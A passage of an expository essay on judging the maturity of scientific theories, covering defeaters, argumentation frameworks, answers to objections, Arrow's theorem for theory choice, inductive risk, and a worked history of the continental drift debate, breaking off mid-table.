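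### Objections to the conclusion and to the link

A defeater is a reason that removes an argument's support for its conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In his best-known example, an object looks red, and then you learn that a red light is shining on it. This undercuts your reason for thinking the object is red, because a white object would look the same, but it doesn't give you a reason to think the object isn't red. Engineers now look for both kinds of defeater in arguments that a system is safe.

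The two affect a theory's probability differently. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the joint is leaking, and then a man tells her he saw it dripping. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance he would say this if the joint leaks and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the probability of a leak rises to 75 per cent.

She then learns that he earns a commission on new joints. If he would have reported a drip with probability 0.6 even if the joint were sound, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability of a leak to 33 per cent. This undercutting defeater brings the probability most of the way back to its starting value. Suppose she had instead found a video of the joint, taken in the same storm, in which it looks dry. If such a video is 19 times as likely with a sound joint as with a leaking one, the probability falls from 75 per cent to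 about 14, and this rebutting defeater leaves her more doubtful than she was before the man spoke.

A critic who has only undercut an argument therefore should not claim to have shown that its conclusion is false. The defender can also go wrong by answering with more evidence of the same kind, just as ten more men on commission would not help the owner much.

Aikin divides successful replies in a similar way. A restoring reply makes the original evidence support the conclusion again, as when the owner learns that the man gave up selling joints years ago. A reestablishing reply supports the conclusion with new evidence, such as a report from a neighbour who also saw the drip and has nothing to sell.

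### Which arguments survive?

In a long dispute, people object to the objections, and it becomes hard to see which arguments are still standing. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives a way to work this out. He ignores what the arguments say and records only which ones attack which. His most cautious method amounts to this:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
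2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers have all been rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and leave any remaining arguments undecided.

Suppose the dispute over the cellar has produced five arguments:

| Name | Argument | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | The joint leaks, because the floor below it is wet after heavy rain. | Groundwater |
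| Groundwater | Rain also raises the groundwater, which would wet the same part of the floor. | Well |
| Well | In a well beside the house, the water stayed two metres below the cellar floor all through the last storm. | Nothing |
| Seller | The previous owner says a plumber replaced the joint last year. | Plumber |
| Plumber | That plumber says he never touched the joint. | Seller |

Nothing attacks Well, so we accept it and reject Groundwater. Groundwater was the only argument attacking Leak, so we accept Leak. Seller and Plumber attack each other. We can't accept either until we have rejected the other, so both stay undecided.

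Dung states the method with a function. For any set of arguments S, F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, meaning that some member of S attacks each of their attackers. Starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly gives:

F(∅) = {Well}
F({Well}) = {Well, Leak}
F({Well, Leak}) = {Well, Leak}

The set has stopped growing, and Dung calls the result the grounded extension.

So far the dispute over the repair has not affected the main question. But a new joint probably wouldn't leak, so Seller should attack Leak as well. Leak then becomes undecided too, because it has an attacker we have not rejected. If the owner finds a bank record of a payment to the plumber for the joint, and nobody can fault it, we accept the record and reject Plumber. We must then accept Seller and reject Leak.

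Dung illustrates deadlock with two arguments about Richard Nixon. Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, which suggests that he wasn't. The cautious method accepts neither argument. Dung also defines a bolder standard that lets a reasoner accept either one, provided that the arguments she accepts don't attack one another and together answer every attack on them.

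An obvious weakness of the procedure is that it rewards whoever speaks last. In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war discuss who is blocking negotiations. One complains that the other's government does not recognise his, and the other replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the other's government a terrorist government, and if the exchange stops there, he wins. The method accepts his charge because nobody has answered it, whether or not it is true. It also treats weak and strong attacks alike. The result therefore describes the state of the debate, which is useful for judging maturity, but doesn't establish who is right. It can also show people what to investigate next. In the original table, the case for a leak depends on the well, so a critic should find out whether the well is connected to the groundwater under the house.

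### What counts as an answer?

The long dispute over whether the Earth moves round the Sun contains good examples of five responses to an objection.

The most satisfying answer to an objection is refutation. Critics of Copernicus said that if the Earth turned, a stone dropped from a tower would land to the west of it, because the ground would move while the stone fell. In 1640 the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi had stones dropped from the mast of a moving galley. They landed at the foot of the mast, so a falling stone keeps the motion it already has.

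A defender can also concede the point and make a narrower claim. Andreas Osiander, who oversaw the printing of Copernicus's book in 1543, wrote in an unsigned preface that the book's hypotheses did not have to be true as long as the calculations fitted the observations. This claim was much easier to defend, but it gave up what Copernicus had argued.

Another response is to amend the theory to add a testable prediction. Copernicus built his planetary orbits out of circles, and his predictions were often no better than those of the old Earth-centred astronomy. Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses and predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631. Gassendi saw the crossing from Paris within a few hours of the predicted time.

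An ad hoc change adds nothing that anyone can test. Galileo's report of mountains on the Moon contradicted the traditional view that heavenly bodies are perfect spheres. Ludovico delle Colombe defended that view by suggesting that an invisible crystal filled the valleys and made the surface smooth. Galileo replied that one could equally claim the crystal was piled up into even higher mountains.

Sometimes a theory's defenders have no adequate reply to an objection. Tycho Brahe pointed out that stars look like small discs. He calculated that if they were so far away that the Earth's motion did not visibly shift them, an ordinary star would have to be about as wide as the Earth's orbit. The Copernican Christoph Rothmann answered that God could make stars as large as he liked, which nobody could check. Brahe was wrong, because the discs are an effect of the eye, the air and the telescope. But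 a fair judge in 1600 would have recorded his objection as unanswered. Wegener's theory was in a similar position in the 1920s, because he had no convincing account of what moved the continents.

### When is a theory worth defending?

Lakatos called the assumptions that a theory's supporters refuse to give up its hard core, and the ones they may change its protective belt. As *Appraising and Amending Theories* explains, a series of changes is progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of those predictions succeed, and the changes develop ideas already in the theory. It is degenerating if supporters keep making changes that fail these tests. Of Le Verrier's two unseen planets, only Neptune passed these tests, and delle Colombe's crystal did not lead to a prediction.

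These tests can be difficult to apply while a dispute is still going on. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but in Copernicus's time nobody could detect the shift. Copernicus said that the stars were too far away. Since he couldn't say how small the shift was, his supporters could have repeated this excuse after every failed search. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured a shift of about a third of a second of arc in the star 61 Cygni. Copernicus's reply had contained a testable prediction, but astronomers needed almost three centuries to test it.

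Meehl argued that supporters should defend a theory this way only if it already has "money in the bank", meaning a record of risky predictions that succeeded or only just missed. By this rule, astronomers in 1859 had good reason to defend Newton's theory and look for Vulcan, because the theory had led them to Neptune thirteen years earlier.

Meehl declined to give strict rules about which assumption to change, but he warned against gerrymandering, which means using an explanation only to excuse the cases where a prediction failed. If a psychologist's prediction holds for students but fails for nurses, and he explains that the nurses were tired, he has to accept that it will also fail for tired students.

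Meehl's rule is hard on new theories, which have had no time to build a record of successful risky predictions. Copernicus had few in 1543, and Kepler made his after persisting with the idea anyway. The rule therefore seems better as a guide to accepting theories than to pursuing them. Kepler was entitled to spend his life on a theory without such a record, but he could not yet expect other astronomers to explain away its failures for him.

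### Two authors who answered in advance

Charles Darwin devoted the sixth chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to difficulties with his theory, and admitted that some still staggered him. He asked why we don't see intermediate forms everywhere if species change gradually, and how natural selection could produce an organ as intricate as the eye or instincts such as the honeybee's. He also asked why crosses between species are usually sterile when crosses between varieties are not. He discussed instinct and sterility in separate chapters.

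Darwin answered the objection about the eye by pointing to simpler eyes in living animals, which show that a partial eye can be useful. He also wrote that "my theory would absolutely break down" if anyone could show that a complex organ could not possibly have formed through many slight changes. He conceded less than it seems, because a critic would have to prove that the organ could not have formed that way.

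Darwin replied to the objection about missing intermediate forms that the fossil record is very incomplete. By itself this reply could excuse any gap, just as the distance of the stars could excuse any failure to see them shift as the Earth moves. But the theory also implies that some intermediates lived at particular times, so people could look for them in rocks of the right age. Neil Shubin and his colleagues wanted to find an animal between fish and the first four-legged animals. The fossils then known suggested that the change took place between about 385 and 365 million years ago, so they searched river deposits about 375 million years old in the Canadian Arctic. In 2004, after several expeditions, they found *Tiktaalik*, which had scales and fins like a fish but also a neck and the beginnings of a wrist.

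Darwin's reply has done well, though this success is less clear-cut than it first appeared. In 2010 other researchers described apparent tracks of four-legged animals in Polish rocks about 390 million years old. If they are right, *Tiktaalik* was a late survivor of an intermediate group, and Shubin's team was somewhat lucky to find it where they looked.

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* is another model of how to answer objections. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a computer could hold a typed conversation so well that a questioner would often mistake it for a person. He then answered nine objections, including that thinking requires a soul and that a machine could never be conscious. He thought people who found thinking machines too dreadful to contemplate needed consolation more than a rebuttal. To the objection that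 mathematicians had proved there are questions any given machine cannot answer, he replied that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits.

Turing also believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and worried that a telepathic questioner could tell the person from the machine. So he proposed putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room". Hardly anyone would now include telepathy among the standard objections, because later researchers could not reliably reproduce the results that had impressed him.

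Ada Lovelace's objection has had the clearest outcome. She wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing first replied that machines often surprised him. This was weak, as he half admitted, since a person can be surprised through carelessness. His better reply was that a machine might learn, and that its teacher would often not know quite what was going on inside it.

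That reply has held up well. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned Go partly by playing against itself, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game it made a move that several experts at first thought was a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated that a human would play that move about one time in ten thousand. It won the game, and its makers could not have told it to play that move. Someone who shares Lovelace's doubts can still say that people gave AlphaGo its goal. That may be a good objection, but it is narrower than hers, so critics also sometimes give up part of an objection and defend the rest.

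### Who has to prove what?

Turing's telepathy-proof room shows that the list of standard objections depends on who makes it. If a theory's supporters choose the list, they can leave out the hardest objections or replace them with weak versions. Govier's appeal to what the audience takes seriously offers some protection, but an audience can be wrong, and supporters can pick a friendly one. It seems safer to take the list from critics' published work and to ask one of those critics whether the supporters have stated each objection fairly.

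The burden of proof is the duty to give reasons first. *The Burden of Proof upon Metaphysical Methods* examines the philosopher George Bealer's attempt to place it on critics of philosophy's standard methods. Bealer held that philosophers may go on using these methods "unless and until a reason for departing from this standard practice is produced". The book advises against relying on this, arguing that philosophers who want to win over their opponents would be prudent to support any claim they assert when someone questions it, however basic it seems.

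This is good advice for anyone defending a contested theory, but it lets a questioner who asserts nothing demand support for every premise, and then for that support, without ever having to defend anything. The book itself concludes that philosophers could not meet this demand for many claims in metaphysics and would be prudent to stop arguing about them. Most people would want to limit the demand before it led to that conclusion.

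Critics can also abuse the criterion by raising objections faster than anyone can answer them. The American creationist Duane Gish did this in public debates so often that the anthropologist Eugenie Scott named it the "Gish gallop". The tactic works because an objection can take ten seconds to state and ten minutes to answer. The number of unanswered objections is therefore a poor measure of a theory's immaturity. Einstein is said to have remarked of the 1931 German book *A Hundred Authors Against Einstein* that one author would have been enough if he were wrong.

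It seems fair to expect supporters to answer the standard objections and critics to say what would count as an answer. For example, a surveyor could agree to drop a groundwater objection if the water stays at least a metre below the cellar floor through two heavy storms. If he then asks for a third storm, he should have to explain what was wrong with the first two.

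## Can the four verdicts be combined into one?

Applying all four criteria gives four verdicts, but people with a decision to make usually want one. Thomas Kuhn faced a similar problem with his own five criteria in his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. He thought a good theory should be accurate, consistent with itself and with accepted theories in related fields, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new findings. He agreed with more traditional philosophers that these criteria guide scientists' choices, but he denied that they determine those choices.

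One reason is that the criteria are imprecise. Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain roughly why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, while Ptolemy needed two. In that sense Copernicus had the simpler theory, but calculating a planet's position took about as much labour with either. The criteria can also conflict, and so can different parts of one criterion. The oxygen theory of burning accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which supporters of phlogiston had hardly tried to do, but the phlogiston theory explained why metals are much more alike than the ores they come from. Chemists could reasonably disagree about which success mattered more.

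### When we can only rank theories

Kuhn thought there were many reasonable rules for combining the criteria and no neutral way to choose between them. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) raised the more worrying possibility that there are no reasonable rules. He treated each criterion as a voter and applied a voting theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

Suppose the owner of the wet cellar ranks three theories on three of the criteria for maturity:

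| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definiteness | Joint | Groundwater | Condensation |
| Evidence | Groundwater | Condensation | Joint |
| Answers to objections | Condensation | Joint | Groundwater |

She decides to prefer whichever theory does better on most criteria. The joint beats groundwater on definiteness and answers, and groundwater beats condensation on definiteness and evidence. But condensation beats the joint on evidence and answers, so whichever theory she picks, another beats it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

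She could instead give three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, which gives all three theories six points. If a new test then moves condensation above groundwater on evidence, condensation rises to seven points, groundwater falls to five, and the joint stays on six. The joint is now ahead of groundwater, although the order of those two has not changed on any criterion.

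Arrow proved that such trouble is unavoidable. If there are at least three theories and the criteria only rank them, no rule can always produce an overall ranking, with ties allowed, and also meet these four conditions:

1. The rule works for any combination of rankings.
2. A theory that beats another on every criterion also beats it overall.
3. The overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion.
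4. There is no criterion on which a better position always guarantees a better position overall.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle, and scoring theories by their place in each ranking breaks the third condition. A strict empiricist might give up the fourth condition by always preferring the theory that fits the data best and using the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha objects that data contain errors. A curve with enough bends can pass through ten faulty measurements exactly and still predict the eleventh badly.

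### Ways round the theorem

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two theories, which is what most of Kuhn's examples involve. But scientists often have more than two to compare, as the owner of the cellar does.

In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) rejects the first condition. New data can change which theory fits best, but they can't change which theory is simplest, so many combinations of rankings could never occur. In his small model of science, with seven theories and two criteria, at most 511 combinations are possible, but a rule that met the first condition would have to handle more than two billion.

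Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted much of this criticism but replied that mathematicians have proved similar impossibility results for many restricted sets of rankings, so Morreau had not shown that science is safe from them. Morreau had himself proved a related result for rules that treat all theories alike, provided that the theories differ in enough ways. Morreau's main objection also seems less useful for judging maturity, because a checklist has to work for theories that nobody has proposed yet, and we can't safely assume which combinations of strengths and weaknesses they will have.

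The economist Amartya Sen found a more promising way out, which is to measure the theories on each criterion instead of only ranking them. Okasha's example is Bayes' rule. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.6 before the evidence and gives the evidence a probability of 0.1, while another has 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying each pair gives 0.06 and 0.12, so the second theory ranks higher overall. If the 0.1 were 0.3, the first theory would rank higher, by 0.18 to 0.12, even though the ranking on each measure would be the same. The rule can meet Arrow's other conditions because it uses the sizes of the numbers as well as their order.

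Sen also showed that measuring each criterion on its own scale is generally not enough to combine them, because gains on one must be comparable with losses on another. Nobody has a way to make that comparison for maturity. Meehl's index measures how much a prediction rules out, but not how much extra precision would make up for an unanswered objection.

Grades are a compromise between rankings and measurements. In Boyer-Kassem (2026), *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, an imaginary astronomer grades each theory on a shared scale from "excellent" down, and the theory's overall grade is the middle one. The astronomer gives Ptolemy "good" for accuracy, "good" for consistency and "fair" for simplicity, and gives Copernicus "good", "bad" and "very good". Both have a middle grade of "good", and Ptolemy wins the tie-break because his other grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double,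 Copernicus wins. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* also uses shared grades to avoid Arrow's result.

Grades therefore avoid Arrow's problem but bring back Kuhn's, since someone still has to decide how much simplicity should count. The grades must also mean the same thing to everyone who uses them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if one appraiser's "good" is another's "fair", the grades may contain no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again.

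### A score, a minimum or a profile

In practice, people who judge something on several criteria usually add up points, require a minimum on each criterion, or report the verdicts separately. Suppose two theories have these grades:

| | Definiteness | Warrant | Evidence | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New theory | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Old theory | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |

If "strong" is worth three points, "fair" two and "weak" one, the new theory scores higher, 10 to 8. If they are worth five, four and zero, the old theory scores higher, 16 to 15. Both scales put the grades in the right order, and nothing about the theories shows which scale is correct. Boyer-Kassem raises the same objection to adding up points.

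In a total, a high mark for evidence can also offset a low mark for definiteness. The owner who thinks something is wrong with the drains could get a high mark for evidence by counting every puddle as support. The verdict on evidence depends on the verdicts on definiteness and warrant, and adding them hides this.

Setting a minimum for every criterion prevents that kind of compensation. If the pass mark is "fair", the old theory passes and the new one fails. This is sensible where a single fault can be fatal, as when an inspector rejects an aircraft with excellent wings but a cracked engine. But it also gives the new theory, which may need only one good experiment, the same result as a theory that is weak on everything. A research council that funded only theories meeting the minimum would reject the new theory because nobody had yet funded a test of it.

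A maturity profile reports the four verdicts side by side, preferably with a sentence explaining each. A research council could use it to see that the new theory needs an experiment, while an engineer who had to rely on one of the theories tomorrow might choose the old one. But readers still have to make the decision themselves. Busy readers may add up the grades in their heads, and partisans will quote whichever verdict suits them.

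It seems best to publish the four verdicts separately and let decision-makers set minimums for their own purposes. Readers who want a total can still calculate one, but they couldn't work out the separate verdicts from a total alone. A modest minimum for definiteness and warrant is reasonable in almost every case, because without them nobody can tell what the verdicts on evidence and answers to objections are about.

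### What a single ladder hides

The best-known scale of maturity is NASA's technology readiness levels, which the agency began to develop in the 1970s. A technology is at level 1 when researchers have observed the basic principles behind it, at level 6 when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and at level 9 when the finished system has worked on a real mission. The scale lets engineers and the officials who fund them describe a technology's maturity in the same terms. It also makes exaggeration difficult, since a company can't easily claim level 9 for a valve that has never flown.

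A single readiness level doesn't show what a technology is ready for. The Ariane 5 rocket used guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well on real flights. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and on its first launch in June 1996 the software produced a number too large for the space reserved for it. The guidance computers shut down, and the rocket broke up about forty seconds after launch. The software was at the top level for Ariane 4, but its record there was only indirect evidence that it would work on Ariane 5.

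In 2020, Hans IJzerman and colleagues proposed nine evidence readiness levels for behavioural science, modelled on NASA's technology readiness levels. They worried that psychologists were offering governments advice about covid-19 that nobody had tested well enough. At the first level, researchers define the problem together with the people it affects. They then review the existing evidence, check their measures and test the solution in settings increasingly like the one where people will use it. A solution reaches the last level when it has worked in a crisis.

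This is a useful list of things to check before advising a government, but it works less well as a ladder when knowledge develops out of order. Suppose a handwashing campaign has reduced infections in several large trials, but nobody has checked the questionnaire its designers used or explained why the campaign works. It has passed a demanding test near the top of the ladder without completing an easier one lower down. A single rating would hide either the trial results or the unfinished work. A profile would show an official both, and the official might reasonably run the campaign while researchers checked the questionnaire.

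### How much maturity is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. He argued that how strong it must be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

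Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and leave decisions to other people. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence is good enough for that figure. In 2000 Heather Douglas added that scientists face such choices long before they reach a conclusion. In her example, pathologists examining the livers of rats exposed to dioxin had to decide which doubtful growths to count as tumours. Their decisions could lead to needless regulation if they counted too many, or leave people exposed to a poison if they counted too few.

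Douglas is right that no report can be entirely free of these choices. Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful, because the same report may go to people with very different amounts to lose. A scientist can help all of them by saying how she handled the doubtful cases and how much the result would change if she had handled them differently.

Suppose a geologist thinks the hillside above a village will slide this winter. She has stated how much rain would trigger the slide and where the debris would go. But her evidence comes from similar hills elsewhere, and she has not answered a critic who thinks the rock underneath drains too well for a slide. Informed people put the chance of a slide anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, so none of them should accept the theory.

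They may still have good reason to act on it. Suppose a slide would do harm that the village council values at £10 million. If a precaution would prevent all of that harm, it is worth taking when:

probability of a slide × harm > cost of the precaution

Dividing the cost by the harm gives the probability above which each precaution is worthwhile, if it is the only one available:

| Precaution | Cost | Worthwhile above |
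|---|---|---|
| Sleep elsewhere on the wettest nights | £20,000 | 0.2% |
| Drain the slope | £1 million | 10% |
| Rebuild the village elsewhere | £8 million | 80% |

Even the lowest estimate is five times the threshold for sleeping elsewhere, and even the highest is far below the threshold for rebuilding the village, so the experts' disagreement doesn't affect either decision. It matters a great deal to the decision about draining the slope. If that were the only option, the council should consider paying for a borehole to check whether the critic is right about the rock.

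High stakes can make up for weak evidence but not for vagueness. If the geologist had said only that some hill in the county might slide one day, the council would not know which village to empty or when.

People can also abuse this reasoning by imagining a larger disaster. If someone claims that the harm would be £10 billion, the threshold for sleeping elsewhere drops to 0.0002 per cent, and hardly anyone could be confident that the probability was lower. But a council that counts such remote dangers must give the same weight to small chances that the precaution itself does harm. Villagers might crash while driving out in heavy rain, or the school where they sleep might stand below a less stable hill.

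### Satisfying the checklist in form only

If money or reputation depends on the four verdicts, a theory's supporters will be tempted to get good verdicts without developing the theory. They can make precise predictions about minor matters and leave the central claim vague. They can list observations that would refute the theory but that nobody expects to see, even if the theory is false. They can count ten results that depend on the same assumption as ten independent lines of evidence, and they can answer their weakest critics' objections at length.

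Something similar has happened with preregistration. Aline Claesen and colleagues examined 27 studies that earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Only two followed their plans exactly. Of the others, one reported all its deviations and nine reported none. There can be good reasons to change a plan, so this doesn't show that the researchers meant to deceive anyone. But a reader who took the badge to mean that a study had followed its plan, or reported every change, would often have been wrong.

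Appraisers can also cheat by exaggerating their marks. Suppose three of them mark a theory's answers to objections out of ten and give it 7, 5 and 4. The average is about 5.3. If the most favourable appraiser raises the 7 to a 10, the average rises to about 6.3, but the middle mark is still 5. Boyer-Kassem recommends middle grades partly because they resist exaggeration, although he notes that no rule meeting his other conditions can prevent it completely. Using the middle mark gives no protection if two of the three appraisers are biased towards the theory.

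The best defence is probably to have the theory's critics use what its supporters have written. Two critics could separately work out what the theory predicts about its central claim. If they get different answers, the claim is not definite, however many figures accompany it. The critics could also estimate how likely each observation that the supporters list as damaging to the theory would be if the theory were false. If every estimate is one in a thousand, the supporters have risked almost nothing by listing those observations.

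Critics may misread a theory on purpose, so its supporters should be able to challenge the critics' reasoning. If a critic has made a mistake, the supporters should be able to point to the sentence he overlooked. If they have to write a new sentence instead, the original statement was incomplete, and the verdict on definiteness should reflect that.

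## How would the criteria have judged theories whose fate is now known?

Geologists argued over continental drift for about half a century before they accepted most of it. The dispute left a long written record, so we can apply the four criteria at several dates, using only what people knew at the time.

### Wegener's case for drift

In 1910 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener noticed on a map how closely the coasts of Brazil and Africa match. He thought it improbable that the continents had drifted apart and set the idea aside until the following year, when he happened to read about fossil evidence for an old land connection between the two.

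Wegener (1922), in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane*, describes the continents as slabs about 100 kilometres thick, floating in a different material that is exposed on the ocean floors. In his account, South America and Africa were one slab until it split in the Cretaceous period and the pieces moved apart like ice floes. North America left Europe much later, and the northern end of that split, near Greenland, opened only in the Quaternary, the most recent geological period. The Andes formed because the front edge of the Americas crumpled as they moved west.

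Wegener had plenty of indirect evidence. A belt of folded rock in South Africa seems to continue near Buenos Aires. About 300 million years ago there were glaciers in South America, South Africa, India and Australia, which is hard to explain if those places have not moved. He compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper. The edges might match by chance, but if the lines of print also run across the tear, the pieces almost certainly belong together.

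For direct evidence, Wegener relied on longitude measurements that expeditions had made in Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907. Wegmann (1948) recounts in *Geological Tests of the Hypothesis of Continental Drift in the Arctic Regions* that the Danish surveyor J. P. Koch calculated a drift of 9 metres a year for the first interval and 32 for the second. Koch warned that the figures were very uncertain and did not agree well with each other. Both were far too high, since Greenland and Europe are separating at about two centimetres a year.

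Better measurements soon cast doubt on the drift rate. In *The Wegener Theory*, the Dutch geophysicist Vening Meinesz (1939) reported that fifteen years of Danish longitude measurements had shown no movement between Greenland and Denmark. He thought that any movement faster than about 20 centimetres a year would probably have shown up. By then geologists also had better estimates of the ages of rocks, which gave South America and Africa much longer to separate. The two continents would have had to move apart at only about 5 centimetres a year, but Greenland would still have had to move about a metre a year if it had left Norway as recently as Wegener thought.

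Wegener's claim about Greenland was definite enough to test, and it was wrong. This counted heavily against his date for the separation but much less against drift in general. Supporters had an independent reason to accept slower rates, so adopting them was not ad hoc. But the instruments of the time could not measure movement that slow.

Other parts of the theory were less definite. Wegmann found that supporters who fitted Greenland against Europe put the same stretch of Greenland's coast in places nearly 1,300 kilometres apart. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit used two positions for Greenland in one book. With that much freedom to place landmasses, supporters could fit the theory to almost any evidence.

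### The objections of the 1920s

In 1926 American petroleum geologists held a symposium on continental drift in New York. *Theory of Continental Drift* (van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and colleagues, 1928), the resulting volume, contains papers by fourteen authors, including two short notes by Wegener. Charles Schuchert, an expert on fossils, complained that Wegener had to stretch the Americas by about 1,500 miles to make the coasts fit. Edward Berry accused Wegener of searching the literature for facts that supported his idea and ignoring the rest. Rollin Chamberlin, a geologist at Chicago, listed eighteen objections.

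The most damaging objection was that the forces Wegener proposed were far too small, as the English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed in 1924. Wegener had suggested that tides pull the continents westward and that a weak effect of the Earth's rotation pushes them away from the poles. Jeffreys argued that tides strong enough to move continents would have stopped the Earth's rotation within a year.

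Vening Meinesz described another difficulty. The ocean floor had to be weak enough for the continents to push through it, yet strong enough to crumple them into mountains.

In the late 1920s the English geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism. Radioactivity heats the Earth's interior, and he suggested that hot rock slowly rises, spreads sideways and sinks again, carrying the continents with it. Holmes admitted that an idea invented to meet the theory's needs had no scientific value until independent evidence supported it. Jeffreys also thought earthquake records showed that the interior was too stiff for continents to move. Holmes had therefore shown that drift might be possible but had not overcome the objection.

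Many opponents of drift explained similar fossils on different continents by proposing land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, call the bridges ad hoc, because the only evidence for them was the fossils they were supposed to explain. Wegener had argued that a bridge made of light continental rock could not sink into denser rock. Vening Meinesz thought newer gravity measurements had shown that it could, and concluded that nobody could yet judge drift.

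### Stripes on the sea floor

Wegmann wrote in 1948 that most of the evidence for or against continental drift was under water. Nobody could yet study the rocks there in detail, so people made assumptions about the sea floor that suited their own views.

In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess suggested that hot rock rises along the mid-ocean ridges, hardens into new sea floor and moves away on both sides. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, at Cambridge, worked out a test. Lawrence Morley in Canada had the same idea, but two journals rejected his paper. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field reverses from time to time. If Hess was right, the sea floor should have magnetic stripes parallel to the ridges, and the pattern on one side should mirror the pattern on the other.

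Geologists were also dating the reversals from lava on land. If the sea floor moves at a steady speed, then:

distance of a reversal from the ridge = speed × age of the reversal

The first stripe boundary can be used to calculate the speed, but the others then have to appear in the right places. In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published a profile that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across a ridge in the South Pacific. It fitted a speed of about 4.5 centimetres a year on each side. At that speed, the reversal then dated to 0.7 million years ago should be about 32 kilometres from the ridge, and the one dated to 2.4 million years ago about 108 kilometres. The boundaries were close to those positions, and the two halves of the profile were nearly mirror images.

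Vine had earlier struggled to fit a steady spreading speed to a ridge off the west coast of North America. Then geologists studying lava in New Mexico discovered a brief change in Earth's magnetic field about 0.9 million years ago. When Vine included it, a steady speed fitted well. He could not have adjusted the lava's date to suit his theory, because other people had measured it for other reasons.

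In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson made another risky prediction, that the faults cutting across the ridges should slip in the opposite direction from the one geologists had assumed. Lynn Sykes confirmed this from earthquake records in 1967. By 1968 several researchers had combined these results into plate tectonics, in which rigid plates carry both continents and sea floor.

Plate tectonics supported Wegener's claim that continents move but corrected his view that they move through the ocean floor. Nobody measured the plates' movement directly until the 1980s, and in 1968 geophysicists still disagreed about what drives it. But they already had such good evidence of movement that not knowing its cause was no longer a strong reason to doubt it.

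This is a reasonable maturity profile for each date:

| | Wegener in 1922 | Drift around 1930 | Plate tectonics in 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definiteness | Fair: dates and directions, but loose reconstructions | Fair: supporters still disagreed about positions | Strong: speeds and directions of movement |
| Warrant | Fair: surveyors could check Greenland, but with no agreed point of failure | Fair: still no agreed point of failure | Strong: stripes and faults could each have proved it wrong |
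| Evidence | Fair: several indirect lines and poor measurements | Fair: much the same | Strong: independent lines, though still indirect |
| Answers to objections | Weak: no adequate force | Weak: Holmes's currents were possible but untested | Fair: the driving force was still in dispute |

The first two columns are almost the same because geologists spent the 1920s arguing about drift much more than testing it. On this profile, a geologist in 1930 had good reason not to accept the theory but to keep working on it.

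### Was it reasonable to reject drift?

Historians disagree about why geologists, especially in the United States, were so hostile to continental drift. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), Naomi Oreskes argues that the lack of a mechanism cannot be the whole explanation, because Holmes had proposed one. She puts more weight on how American geologists thought geology should be done. They believed in patiently comparing several hypotheses, and Wegener seemed to them to be arguing for just one. Many also used a simple model of the Earth's crust that worked well for their surveys but was hard to reconcile with drift.

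Fano and Macchia doubt that these principles had so much influence. Rollin Chamberlin's father, Thomas, had written the classic defence of keeping several hypotheses in mind. Yet they note, drawing on the philosopher Ronald Giere's account, that Rollin seemed more concerned with protecting his father's theory of how the Earth formed than with following his method.

Henry Frankel, who wrote the four-volume history *The Continental Drift Controversy*, is more sympathetic to the geologists. He argues that before the 1960s every solution on either side faced serious difficulties, and that geologists changed their minds once evidence from the sea floor gave supporters of drift a solution without such difficulties.

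Fano and Macchia try to settle the question with Bayes' rule. They estimate how probable each piece of evidence available in the early 1930s was if drift was true and if it was false:

| Evidence | If drift is true | If drift is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
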